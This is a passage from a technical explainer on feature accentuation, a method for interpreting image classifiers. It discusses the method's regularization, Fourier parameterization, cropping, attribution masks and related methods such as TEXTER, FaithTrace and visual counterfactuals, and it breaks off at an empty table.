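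For this reason, the result of the test may not carry over to every kind of feature. All 50 images were accentuated towards class logits, which belong to the same layer and have similar scales, so the test does not show that a λ chosen for logits would suit a unit in the middle of the network. In their own experiments, Hamblin and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for units in mixed4e. They used mostly values from 1 to 10 when they studied how λ affects the similarity between the internal activations for accentuated and natural images of a class. They also report that the effect of λ depends on the regularization layer and on how the optimizer represents the image.

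The sensitive region excludes only useless settings. Within it, the same iguana can look slightly or strongly like a terrapin, depending on λ, and the distances don't determine which version is the better explanation. A viewer therefore can't use how dramatic the accentuated picture looks to judge how strongly the original photograph excited the feature. Comparing pictures for several features is safer if they share the same λ and scale, but even then a large change may mean only that the response was easy to raise.

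### What closeness in a layer guarantees

The stripes suggest that early layers measure similarity more as people do, and experiments on human judgments partly support this. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of an image and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They checked how often different distance measures agreed with the participants. Guessing at random would give 50% agreement. Pixel distance reached 63.2%, distances computed from three trained networks reached between 67.0% and 68.9%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

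Network distances thus closed between a third and a half of the gap between pixel distances and people in matching human judgments. Networks with random weights gave little improvement, so the gain depends on training and not just the architecture. But these distances combined several layers and rescaled the activations at each position, whereas feature accentuation uses the raw distance in a single layer, which may match human judgments less well.

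In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) tested individual stages of the network CORnet-S on the same set of judgments by fitting a model of human choices to each stage's activations. Agreement was 68.5% for the earliest stage, 68.9% and 68.8% for the two middle stages, and 67.7% for the last. A measure based on pixel distance reached 63.3%. So for distortions such as blur and noise, early layers contain about as much of the relevant information as later ones.

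They also tried a hand-designed representation of local contrast at several scales, which emphasizes edges but is not learned from images. It reached only 64.5%. Boosting faint edges may therefore be only part of the reason early layers match human judgments better than pixels do.

For pairs of images that differed in content or composition instead of quality, however, the earliest stage agreed with people 74.7% of the time and the third stage 85.5%. Accentuation can change an image's apparent content, for instance by turning skin into something like a shell, so an early layer may be a poor guide to how large such a change seems to a person. Zhao and colleagues fitted their models to human judgments, so their figures reflect what information each stage contains, not how well the unadjusted distance would perform.

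Models and people can differ even in how they respond to faint patterns. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compared human vision with large models trained on broad collections of images, such as DINO and OpenCLIP. Some of the models resembled human vision in certain respects, especially in how one pattern hides another. But the models tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people, and their responses varied irregularly with the fineness of the pattern. InceptionV1 is a different kind of model and may not behave the same way. If it has similar gaps, though, some patterns that people can see will barely change the activations in mixed3a, so gradient ascent can add them with little penalty wherever they raise the response.

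Hamblin and colleagues use the penalty mainly to make the model process the altered image in much the same way as the original, rather than to make the two look alike to people. This is meant to let the altered image explain the original response. Feather and colleagues point out that if two images match exactly at one stage of a feedforward network, they match at every later stage. But an accentuated image can never match its seed exactly in a layer before the feature, because the feature's response would then be unchanged. The two images therefore have to differ in the regularization layer, and the objective favors the differences that later layers amplify most, so a small distance in mixed3a can still lead to a large difference in later layers.

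The penalty also allows the response to rise for a different reason than the one that originally made it high. For example, the terrapin logit might be the sum of a scale detector's output and a shell detector's output, which are 3 and 0 for the iguana image. If raising either output by 1 causes the same distance in mixed3a, the objective scores both changes equally. But only the stronger scales would help explain the original response, since the iguana had no shell.

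Caricaturization avoids this problem by fixing its direction according to what was active in the photograph. Feature accentuation is less protected against it. Gradient ascent begins by strengthening detectors that were already active, but its changes may activate others, as in DeepDream. A random crop or a little added noise could also activate the shell detector, and the optimizer can then strengthen the shell too.

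## Image parameterization, cropping and the full procedure

The objective determines which images score well, but gradient ascent takes a limited number of steps and doesn't search every image. The result also depends on how the program stores the image, which crops it draws and the step size. With the same photograph, feature and penalty, different choices of these settings can produce anything from unreadable noise to a change people can recognize.

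### Pixels and weighted waves

Feature accentuation stores an image as the waves of its Fourier transform. The simplest alternative is a list of pixel values, which gradient ascent would adjust individually. Each wave is a pattern of stripes covering the whole picture, and its frequency is the number of times the pattern repeats. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail. The transform gives each wave a complex coefficient, a + ib, which records how strong the wave is and where its crests lie.

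Switching from pixels to waves makes little difference by itself. A plain gradient step on the coefficients changes the image in the same way as a plain gradient step on the pixels, apart from the overall size of the step. The difference comes from weights that favour low frequencies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert proposed this weighted version for feature visualization, and Hamblin and colleagues recommend it for most accentuations. It calculates the image as

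x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where ⊙ multiplies each coefficient in z by the matching weight in w. The formal definition of accentuation leaves out w. With the weights included, the optimization has to start from the photograph's coefficients divided by w, so that multiplying by w gives back the original photograph.

Suppose each wave's weight is 1 divided by its frequency. A wave that repeats twice across the image then has a weight of 0.5, and one that repeats 100 times has a weight of 0.01. If both coefficients in z change by the same amount, the low-frequency wave changes the image 50 times as much. In plain gradient ascent, the ratio would be 50², or 2,500, because the weights also scale the gradient with respect to z.

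Hamblin and colleagues use an optimizer called Adam, which largely removes this second factor. It changes each number by about

η × m / √s

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that number's gradient and s is a running average of the squared gradient. Numbers with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts, which brings the ratio back to roughly 50.

Adam also helps explain why storing the image as pixels works badly. At the first step m / √s is 1 or −1, so every pixel value rises or falls by η, depending on the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same kind of step to create adversarial examples. When Hamblin and colleagues compared ways of storing the image, the pixel version tended to produce adversarial noise, while the weighted Fourier version made visible and meaningful changes.

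Earlier researchers tried to suppress high frequencies by blurring the image at each step or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, but these methods also remove genuine edges, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The weights only slow down changes to high frequencies, so a seed image keeps its own fine detail, and new detail can still appear if the gradient pushes towards it over many steps.

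### Changing only the phase

Fel and colleagues proposed a stricter method called MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization. They wanted to visualize features in deep networks, where they found that high frequencies eventually get through despite the weights. MACO writes each coefficient as

z = re^{iφ}

The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ gives the position of its crests. For example, the coefficient 3 + 4i has a magnitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. MACO fixes every magnitude and optimizes only the phases, which halves the number of values to adjust. It also averages the pixel gradients from all the optimization steps into a transparency map, which fades out the parts of the picture that mattered least.

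The justification is that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Combining the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another usually produces an image that looks like the second photograph, because the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges. However, Guyader and colleagues (2004), cited by Fel and colleagues, concluded that people rely on magnitude when they categorize scenes rapidly.

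When MACO starts from noise, it sets each magnitude to the average across ImageNet photographs. Those averages can't reproduce a particular photograph, so Hamblin and colleagues used the seed image's magnitudes instead. The resulting pictures were slightly noisier than the weighted Fourier ones and had lower contrast. The researchers believe MACO is too constrained for feature accentuation, but suggest it may still suit deeper models.

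This is probably because fixed magnitudes fix the total contrast at each frequency, so MACO can make a detail stronger only by reducing contrast elsewhere in the picture. Suppose the waves about fine enough to draw the folds on the iguana's neck have a total contrast of 100 units, measured by squaring the values they add at each pixel and summing the squares, and that the neck has 10 of those units. Doubling the depth of the folds would raise the neck's share to 40 units, because the values are squared, and leave 60 for the rest of the picture instead of 90. Contrast at these frequencies would have to fall by about 18% elsewhere, since √(60/90) ≈ 0.82.

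This constraint is awkward for a method meant to exaggerate one part of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. The weighted Fourier version doesn't have this constraint, because it can make the waves stronger.

### Crop sizes

At each step, accentuation draws 16 random transformations and averages the objective over them. Each transformation crops a box from the picture and enlarges it to fill the network's input. Hamblin and colleagues place the boxes uniformly across the picture, whereas the original version of MACO placed more of them near the centre. Uniform placement seems sensible for accentuation, since the relevant detail in a photograph may be near an edge.

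Small boxes make the result sharper. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a box 5% as wide is about 11 pixels across. Enlarging the box to fill the network's input lets gradient ascent improve details that were too fine at their original size to have much effect on the response.

But using only small boxes scatters tiny hallucinations across the picture. The network processes each enlarged patch as if it were a whole photograph, so a tiny terrapin in the patch can raise the terrapin logit. These details are especially unhelpful here because the aim is to explain the response to the full photograph, where a tiny terrapin might have little effect.

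Hamblin and colleagues got the most balanced pictures by mixing the full range of crop sizes at every step. When crop widths are drawn evenly between 5% and 99% of the picture's width, typically three or four of the 16 crops are less than a quarter as wide as the picture. Averaging over all 16 should therefore discourage details that work only in close-up. Suppose a miniature terrapin raises the logit by 8 in one crop and has no effect in the other 15. The average gain is 0.5, while the distance penalty applies in every crop where the change affects the regularization layer.

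### Noise and learning rate

The transformations also include random noise. *Feature Accentuation* reports that the method works well without noise, but that adding some tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas. With a lot of noise, the distance penalty dominates and the image doesn't visibly change.

Fel and colleagues measured how cropping and added noise affect the images MACO generates from noise. They used FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a newer type of network than InceptionV1). With both augmentations, the optimized logits averaged about 5.1, and the FID score, which measures how far a set of images differs from natural ones, was 208. Without cropping, the logits averaged 8.2 and the FID score worsened to 299. With neither augmentation, the logits averaged 11.7 and the FID score was about 325. The augmentations therefore made the images more natural but reduced the response.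 These tests used no seed image or layer penalty, so the numbers may not carry over to accentuation.

The learning rate matters more when the optimization starts from a photograph than when it starts from noise. An image grown from noise has no original to stay close to, so large early steps do little harm. Hamblin and colleagues found that when the optimization starts from a photograph, a rate suitable for noise can move the image far from the original in the first few steps, and it never returns. They show this with the hummingbird logit at two learning rates, the lower of which kept the image similar to the photograph.

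The form of the penalty may contribute to this problem. The distance is zero at the start, so the penalty gives gradient ascent no direction to follow, and the first step depends almost entirely on the feature response. Adam takes that step at full size, however small the gradient. Because the penalty uses the unsquared distance, its pull on the activations does not get stronger as they move further away. Raising λ strengthens the pull but doesn't make the first step smaller.

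### The procedure step by step

Hamblin and colleagues give their most complete settings for an experiment in which they accentuated photographs towards their correct class in InceptionV1. To accentuate one photograph:

1. Choose the feature, the regularization layer (mixed3a here) and the regularization strength λ.
2. Convert the photograph into Fourier coefficients and divide them by the weights w.
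3. Convert the current coefficients back into an image.
4. Draw 16 random boxes with widths between 0.05 and 0.99 of the picture. Crop the image to each box, enlarge the crops, and add Gaussian and uniform noise with σ = 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
5. Apply exactly the same crops and noise to the original photograph.
6. Run all the crops through the network. For each pair, take the feature response to the altered crop and subtract λ times the distance between the two crops' activations in mixed3a.
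7. Average the 16 results, calculate the gradient with respect to the coefficients, and update them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until there have been 100 updates, then convert the final coefficients into an image.

The noise in step 4 has a standard deviation of about five levels out of 255. It wouldn't stop every adversarial change. If a logit were just a weighted sum of the pixels, for example, an adversarial pattern would on average change it by the same amount with or without the noise.

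Hamblin and colleagues report that these settings generally work well, apart from λ and the regularization layer. They kept the rest unchanged for the four other networks they tested.

### Settings for single units

Accentuating a single unit requires larger crops. In their experiment with human participants, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated individual units in mixed4e using crop boxes at least 0.6 times as wide as the image. They set λ = 0.1 and again used the mixed3a penalty and 100 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.

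They say that the larger minimum box size is necessary for single units but don't explain why. It is probably because a unit responds at a fixed position in the network's input. A class logit can respond to an iguana almost anywhere in a crop, but a unit at the centre depends mainly on the part of the picture that the crop puts there. If the box is 0.6 times as wide as the picture, that part is at most a fifth of the picture's width to the left or right of the picture's centre. If the box is 0.05 times as wide, it can be almost anywhere, so gradient ascent would try to create the feature all over the picture.

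### Faccent and other software

Hamblin and colleagues released their implementation as Faccent, an open-source library for generating accentuations. It extends Lucent, a feature visualization library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Lucent contains objective functions, ways of storing images and supporting tools, and users can write their own objectives and combine them. Accentuation also needs the seed image and the layer penalty.

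Serre Lab's *Horama*, a small library that began as the code for MACO, also includes an implementation of feature accentuation. Its developers emphasize experimentation and describe only the MACO part as an official reproduction. The defaults for accentuation in version 0.3.0 of *Horama* are very different from the settings that Hamblin and colleagues published:

| Setting | *Feature Accentuation* | *Horama* 0.3.0 |
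|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Crops per step | 16 | 6 |
| Box width, as a share of the picture | 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Some of these numbers are not directly comparable. *Horama* uses pixel values from −2.5 to 2.5 by default, so noise of 0.05 is a smaller share of its range than noise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its default image is 1,000 pixels wide, so its boxes are 200 to 250 pixels across and need little resizing for a network with a 224-pixel input. But each crop covers at most a quarter of the image's width, and Hamblin and colleagues found that using only small crops leads to miniature hallucinations.

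Another, more basic difference is that the accentuation function in *Horama* has no setting for a regularization layer. It has a penalty weight, but so do the functions that start from noise, so this weight may not control the distance from the photograph at all. Anyone who uses the library to explain a response should check what the penalty measures before treating the result as an accentuation in the sense of Hamblin and colleagues.

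### Choices made by eye

Hamblin and colleagues chose the Fourier version, the range of crops and the lower learning rate largely by looking at example pictures. To compare pixels, weighted Fourier coefficients and MACO, they picked the most natural-looking result for each, as they did for the regularization layers. They include more examples to show that the effects are consistent, but they don't measure which settings produce the most accurate explanations.

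Choosing settings this way is reasonable if the aim is a picture that people can interpret, but it becomes a problem when the model depends on something that looks unnatural. Suppose a classifier recognizes one class partly by a faint, fine-grained pattern that the camera left in its training photographs. An accurate accentuation would strengthen that pattern, but the Fourier weights slow its growth, the added noise may disrupt it, and a researcher comparing the results by eye might reject any setting that let it through. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with MACO, noting that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

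## Whether a changed region shows that the feature was present

The regions that change in an accentuated image don't always show what the model responded to in the original. Suppose the settings produce a natural-looking image in which the iguana's neck has changed and the background has not. A viewer will probably conclude that the terrapin logit responded to the neck in the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation* describes this as the intuitive reading but gives two cases in which it fails.

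### The inference step by step

The reasoning from the changed neck to the original photograph goes roughly as follows:

1. The neck changed noticeably during the optimization.
2. The optimizer favours changes that raise the response by more than they cost in distance, so changing the neck must have raised the terrapin logit.
3. Changing a region raises the response by strengthening something there that the feature already responded to.
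4. Therefore, the neck in the original photograph contained something that the terrapin logit responded to.

We can check whether the neck changed by comparing the two pictures. We can also usually assume that the change raised the logit, although a few changes may be left over from an early step or an unusual crop. It is less safe to assume that the optimizer strengthened something already there, because the gradient measures how much the response would rise if the neck changed rather than how much the neck contributed to the original response.

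For example, suppose a region can contribute anything from 0 to 10 to the terrapin logit, depending on how much it looks like a turtle. A region that contributes 3 could add another 7, one that contributes 0 could add 10, and one that contributes 10 could add nothing. If changes to all three are penalized equally, the region whose contribution can increase most is the one where the feature was absent.

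### The school bus

Hamblin and colleagues show this by accentuating the iguana photograph towards the logits it inhibits most, which are those of the classes the iguana counts most strongly against. One of these is "school bus". The picture changes a great deal, even though the model detected nothing like a school bus in the original. Someone who saw only the altered picture could easily think the model had detected one.

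If changing an image of an iguana raised its school-bus logit from −4 to 6, we would learn what the model treats as a school bus and where on the iguana one can be drawn with the least change. But the increase wouldn't explain the model's original response, which was negative.

Inhibition can also make this inference backwards, because the optimizer can raise a response by removing something from the image. Suppose reptile scales lower the school-bus logit by 3 and a patch of yellow paint would raise it by 2. Smoothing away the scales then raises the logit more than adding the paint, so the neck might change most because it held the strongest evidence against a school bus.

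An easy precaution is to check the model's response to the original image before accentuating it. If the school-bus logit is much lower for the iguana than for most photographs, there is no positive response to explain. But the logit is a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which regions contributed to it. A high terrapin logit might come entirely from the iguana's neck, even if the optimizer's main change is to turn a nearby rock into a shell.

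### An image that already shows the feature

The opposite problem arises when an image already expresses the feature fully. Hamblin and colleagues point out that such an image won't change because it is already at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

The distance penalty can also leave a photograph unchanged even though a change would raise the response. Few ordinary photographs are likely to be perfect examples of a feature, but part of a photograph may come close enough that improving it would raise the response by less than the added penalty.

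A region may stay the same because it is irrelevant to the feature or because it is already an excellent example of it. Comparing the original and changed images does not show which, just as it does not show whether a changed detail was strengthened or invented.

### Using an attribution map as a mask

Hamblin and colleagues therefore add an attribution map as the last component of the method. The map estimates how much each region of the original photograph contributed to the response, and its values determine the opacity of the accentuated picture. The accentuation is fully visible where the opacity is 1 and hidden where it is 0.

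Attributions can have any scale, so the method has to convert them to opacities between 0 and 1. Heatmaps usually do this separately for each image, setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. This discards differences in attribution strength between images, which are needed to judge whether the feature was present. *Feature Accentuation* gives the example of bananas, where this scaling reduces their importance in a photograph full of them and exaggerates any slight resemblance to them in a photograph without any.

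The alternative is to compare each value with attributions from many natural images. For a given feature, the method computes a map for every image in a sample X and puts all the values into one ordered list a. The user chooses two percentiles, p₁ and p₂, and looks up the attributions at those positions in the list:

c₁ = P(a, p₁) and c₂ = P(a, p₂)

An attribution u in any of the maps then receives the opacity

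- 0 if u ≤ c₁
- (u − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁) if c₁ < u < c₂
- 1 if u ≥ c₂

If the cut-offs c₁ and c₂ are 0.2 and 0.8, an attribution of 0.5 gives an opacity of (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. These cut-offs are attribution values, though the user might have obtained them by choosing the 90th and 99th percentiles.

Here is how the two kinds of scaling treat three regions in each of three invented photographs, when the feature is the banana logit:

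| Photograph | Attributions | Opacity, scaled within the image | Opacity, scaled across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas everywhere | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One banana | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| No bananas | 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Scaling within each image gives all three photographs the same mask, whereas scaling across images shows the whole accentuation for the first photograph and none of it for the last. The school-bus case requires scaling across images, because the mask then hides the entire alteration if every part of the iguana has a low attribution for "school bus" compared with photographs of buses.

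The mask helps less with a region that already expresses the feature fully. The region appears at full opacity but looks the same as in the original. The viewer can see where the feature was but has to guess what it was, as with an ordinary heatmap.

The result also depends on the sample and the percentiles. Suppose the sample has 1,000 photographs and each map is a 7 × 7 grid, which gives 49,000 values. With p₁ at the 90th percentile, about 4,900 positions will be at least partly visible, whether or not the feature appears anywhere in the sample. If the feature were a school bus and all the photographs showed reptiles, some patches of reptile would still rank high enough to be visible, unless most of the attributions were tied at zero. A sample of only buses might instead hide a small bus in another photograph. The sample therefore needs to include both images that contain the feature and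 images that don't.

### Which maps can serve as a mask

*Feature Accentuation* leaves the choice of attribution method open. But some methods would reproduce the very error that the mask is supposed to correct.

Lappe, Bognár and colleagues point out in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* that gradients carry no information about whether a feature is present in the image. A plain gradient map can therefore highlight pixels where a change would strongly increase a feature's activation, even if the feature is barely active.

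Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of two detectors. One has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The other has an activation of 0 and a weight of 2, so it contributes nothing. The gradient of the logit with respect to each detector's activation is its weight, so the inactive detector looks four times as important. A mask based on these gradients would show where the optimizer could most easily add something new.

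Hamblin and colleagues use Grad-CAM for their misclassified photographs. It multiplies its weights by the activations, so an inactive detector adds nothing to the map. It particularly suits class logits in InceptionV1, because that network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and then takes one weighted sum of these averages to get the logit. Grad-CAM's map for that layer, before it sets negative values to zero, therefore divides the logit exactly among the positions, apart from a constant.

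The division is exact, but the grid of positions is coarse. In a 7 × 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and each cell's activations also depend on the surrounding area. So the mask can select the iguana's neck but not a particular detail on it.

### A barber shop and some arrows

Hamblin and colleagues use the masked accentuations to explain misclassifications. They accentuate the logit of the wrongly predicted class so that the viewer can share the model's "hallucination".

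In one example, the network classified a barber shop as a truck. The researchers attribute this to the network mistaking a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In another example, it classified a photograph of archery equipment as a chainsaw. They suggest that the orange tips of the arrows resembled the handle and the grey shafts resembled the blade.

The predicted class has the highest of the 1,000 logits, so these cases start from a real response, unlike the school bus case. The explanations are specific enough to be useful if they are right. But they come from looking at the pictures, and the paper doesn't test whether the truck logit depends on the folds in the curtain.

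A changed region may not show that the feature was present, for two reasons. A person who already knows that the answer is "chainsaw" will look for a handle and a blade, and will accept long grey things next to orange things as a match. The optimizer also creates some of the resemblance, because it will make the arrows look more like a chainsaw if that raises the logit, even if the logit was originally high for another reason.

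A diagnosis is a claim about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues describe a similar claim, that feature visualizations give people precise information about which image features cause a unit to activate. To test such a claim, we have to change the supposed cause and see how the response changes.

For the arrows, a researcher could recolour the orange tips blue in the *original* photograph and change nothing else. If this lowered the chainsaw logit from 9 to 5, while a similar change to an equally large patch elsewhere lowered it only to 8.8, that would be good evidence that the orange tips mattered. If both edits lowered the logit by about the same amount, the network might have been responding to something else, or it might be sensitive to any disturbance.

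Covering the arrows completely would be a weaker test. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, note that masking a region cannot separate "snake body" from "scaly texture", because nearly the same pixels would be masked for both. Covering the curtain would likewise remove its folds, colour and outline together. Flattening the folds while keeping the colour and outline would test the explanation that Hamblin and colleagues give.

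Their explanation can also be tested on other photographs. If the network responds to folds as it does to the side of a truck, wrinkled curtains should generally produce higher truck logits than smooth ones. A researcher could write down this prediction before running the photographs through the network. An explanation thought of after seeing the accentuation has not yet been tested in this way.

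Even a correct account of the chainsaw logit may not fully explain the mistake, because the classification depends on the other logits too. Suppose the chainsaw logit is 9 and the logit for "bow" is 8.5, when photographs of archery usually give "bow" a 12. The main problem might be that the bow is partly out of the frame. Since a feature can be any direction, one could investigate this by accentuating the chainsaw logit minus the bow logit, with a 1 for "chainsaw" and a −1 for "bow" in v. This would favour changes that affect the choice between the two classes over changes that raise both logits.

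### One channel in several photographs

The inference that the feature was present is better supported for channels inside the network. A channel in a convolutional layer already has an activation at each position, so Hamblin and colleagues use this grid of activations as the mask and don't need a separate attribution method. If the feature response is the channel's total activation, each value in the grid is exactly that position's contribution to the total. The same works for any direction that combines channels, using the dot product of the direction with the activations at each position.

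They accentuate the same channel in several photographs to show the different ways it appears in natural images. This is useful because a channel deep in the network has no class name. The InceptionV1 unit that responded to both dog fur and a spoon is a good candidate. If accentuation works as intended, it should strengthen the spoon's colour and texture in one photograph and the dog's fur in another. Comparing the two would suggest what the unit detects.

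One of the features in the paper is a neuron that responds to knots. To find out how general the neuron is, a researcher could accentuate it in photographs of, for example, a tied shoelace, a coiled rope and a pretzel. If the optimizer tightened the crossing strands in each, that would support a description such as "strands that cross and wrap around each other". If it turned everything into rope, the neuron might depend on the texture of rope, or the penalty might be too weak to keep the pictures close to the photographs.

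Variety among the pictures isn't enough to show that a channel has many manifestations. The accentuations start from different photographs, so they will look different even if the channel responds to the same small detail in all of them. Comparing what changed in the visible regions is more informative. The activation grid is exact, but each activation depends on an area of the picture around its position, so the mask doesn't determine which detail in that area was responsible.

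### Whether the mask joins "where" and "what"

*Feature Accentuation* claims that the method shows both what in an image causes a feature's response and where it is. When the mask is used, an attribution map estimates where the original response came from, and a separate calculation, the optimization, shows what would make the response stronger. The finished picture combines the two results by location, but they may concern different details.

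If the terrapin logit originally responded to the scales on the neck and the optimizer drew a shell there, the mask would still correctly reveal the neck, but the explanation would misidentify the feature as a shell.

A closer link would require examining the detectors between the image and the logit. If the logit rose by 4, for example, a researcher could estimate how much of the increase came through detectors already active in that region of the original. If 3 came through the already active scale detector and 1 through a previously inactive shell detector, the result would mostly support the inference that the feature was present. If those amounts were reversed, the result would count against it. The mask can't distinguish these cases because it is computed from the original photograph alone.

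Any faults in the attribution method also affect the masked picture. If the map highlights the wrong region, the mask hides the relevant change and shows an irrelevant one. A map that barely depends on the network's trained weights would be a poor basis for a mask, even if the accentuation were good. These mistakes may be harder to notice in a masked picture than in a heatmap, because the viewer sees a natural-looking detail instead of a coloured blob.

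Feature accentuation usefully combines evidence from local attribution and global visualization, but it does not prove that the feature was present. Hamblin and colleagues caution that realistic images are not automatically effective explanations, and recommend using accentuation together with attribution maps and concept-based methods.

### Visualizing only the neurons behind one prediction

Another way to make a visualization local is to choose the feature based on the photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) does this with TEXTER, a system whose final output describes a classifier's prediction in words.

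TEXTER first uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class. This method averages a neuron's gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the neuron's activation. If the logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, the result is activation times weight. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 scores 1.5, and an inactive neuron scores 0, whatever its weight. TEXTER then takes the six highest-scoring neurons and uses MACO to synthesize an image that maximizes the sum of their activations.

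Choosing the neurons this way avoids the school-bus problem, because an inactive neuron gets no credit. But the synthesis itself doesn't use the photograph, so the image made for a neuron that responded to a spoon could still show a dog's head.

For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the network gave the synthesized picture the same class as the original. ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but this rose to 99% when the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a trained module that rewrites the activations as a longer list with few active entries. These results show that the pictures contain evidence for the predicted class, but not that it is the same evidence as in the photograph, since a typical picture of the class would also pass.

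TEXTER then compares the picture with a bank of candidate phrases using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. For a photograph of a water snake that a classifier labeled a stick insect, it returned phrases such as "slender antennae". The researchers concluded that the classifier had responded to twig-like fragments in the background as if they were an insect's limbs. This explanation is plausible but, as with the barber shop, needs a test on the photograph itself. The researchers acknowledge that a phrase can fit well without describing the evidence the model used.

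### Synthesizing towards a target computed from the image

Yamauchi and colleagues later criticized TEXTER's pictures because they may include elements that weren't directly involved in the decision. For each phrase, such as "vibrant blue plumage", their newer system, FaithTrace, finds a direction in the classifier's feature space along which the photograph's features match the phrase better, according to CLIP. It gives priority to phrases whose directions increase the predicted logit fastest.

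To check what these directions mean, the researchers synthesize an image x′ whose features come as close as possible to a target:

minimize ‖f(x′) − (f(x₀) + α v_t)‖²

Here f(x₀) is the list of features for the original photograph, v_t is the phrase's direction scaled to length 1, and α is the step size, set to 100. The target therefore depends on the photograph, and α fixes how far to move. In feature accentuation, the size of the move instead depends on how much response the optimizer can gain per unit of distance.

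The published examples look reasonable. The target for "vibrant blue plumage" produces blue, feather-like structures, and the target for "perched on rock" produces rocky textures. However, this method measures distance only in the features passed to the final classification step. The synthesized picture therefore may not keep the photograph's layout, and it shows little about where the feature was.

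FaithTrace has a similar problem, because its score doesn't require a phrase to describe something in the photograph. In a network such as ResNet-50, each logit is a weighted sum of the final features, so its gradient with respect to those features is the same for every photograph, although the phrase's direction varies somewhat. A model that sees the photograph writes 30 of the 130 candidate phrases, and a language model that receives only the class name writes the other 100.

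With ResNet-50, FaithTrace's best phrases had an average directional score of 0.060, compared with 0.031 for TEXTER and −0.041 for randomly chosen phrases. But FaithTrace chooses its phrases from the bank by this same score, so it was bound to score highest.

One of FaithTrace's examples has some outside evidence to support it. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat" for a photograph of a jay that a classifier had mislabeled as a little blue heron. Yamauchi and colleagues report that most of the training photographs of that heron show wetlands, which makes it more likely that the background caused the error. Putting the same jay in front of a different background would test this more directly.

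### Finding a related image from the expected category

Lappe and colleagues asked why neurons in the macaque visual cortex that normally prefer bodies also respond to certain objects. For each such object, they looked for an image of a body that excites the same neuron for similar reasons, then highlighted what the two have in common, without synthesizing anything.

They first fit an encoding model, which predicts a neuron's response as the dot product of a network's activations a and a learned list of weights w. The body images are 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in various poses. For the object and each body image, they multiply each activation by its weight in w, then choose the body image whose weighted activations have the highest cosine similarity to the object's. The weighting makes the comparison ignore resemblances that don't matter to the neuron.

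To make the heatmaps, they give each network feature i the weight

β_i = (a_in,i w_i)(a_out,i w_i) / (‖a_in ⊙ w‖ ‖a_out ⊙ w‖)

where a_in belongs to the body image and a_out to the object. Suppose the object's activations are (3, 0, 1), the body's are (2, 4, 0), and every entry of w is 1. Only the first feature is active in both images. It gets a weight of 6 / (√20 × √10) ≈ 0.42, and the others get 0. A plain gradient map would weight all three equally, including the one that is absent from the object.

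Lappe and colleagues also address the problem of scaling by giving each feature's gradient map a length of 1 before combining the maps. When the activations aren't negative, the total intensity of the heatmap can't exceed the similarity of the two images, so a poor match produces a faint heatmap without any need for a sample or percentile.

In the recordings, long parts of objects often matched arms or shoulders, and other parts matched tails, heads or torsos. The same object could match a leg for one recording site and a torso for another. Some objects excited a site strongly but resembled none of the bodies in the site's preferred images, and their maps were appropriately faint. The neurons may have responded to something missing from the body images, or the encoding model may have failed to capture what they preferred.

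Lappe and colleagues suggest that the method could also help explain artificial vision systems. For the misclassified barber shop, a researcher could use the weights of the truck logit to search for the most similar photograph of a truck. If that truck had a ribbed side, and the heatmaps highlighted both the ribs and the folds of the curtain, this would support Hamblin and colleagues' explanation. Both photographs would be real, so the optimizer couldn't have created the resemblance. But the highlighted regions would still depend on an attribution method and any faults it has, and the viewer would still have to work out what the curtain and the truck had in common.

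## Accentuation compared with visual counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explanation is an altered photograph that shows what would have to change for a classifier to classify it differently. For example, black and white stripes might be added to a photograph of a horse until the classifier labels it "zebra". *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for such an image. The classifier must assign it to a chosen target class with high probability, it must look like a natural photograph, and it must differ from the original by only the smallest meaningful change needed to reach the target class. An adversarial example also changes the classifier's output, but a person looking at the image can't see why the output changed.

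Feature accentuation is closely related, since it also alters a photograph slightly to raise a response. *Feature Accentuation* lists high-quality counterfactuals among its results. But its objective doesn't include the classifier's answer, so an accentuated image isn't necessarily a counterfactual.

### Changing an answer and amplifying a response

Suppose InceptionV1 gives the iguana photograph a logit of 12 for "iguana" and 7 for "terrapin", and that all the other logits are too low to matter. Here are four alterations with invented results:

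| Alteration | Iguana logit | Terrapin logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
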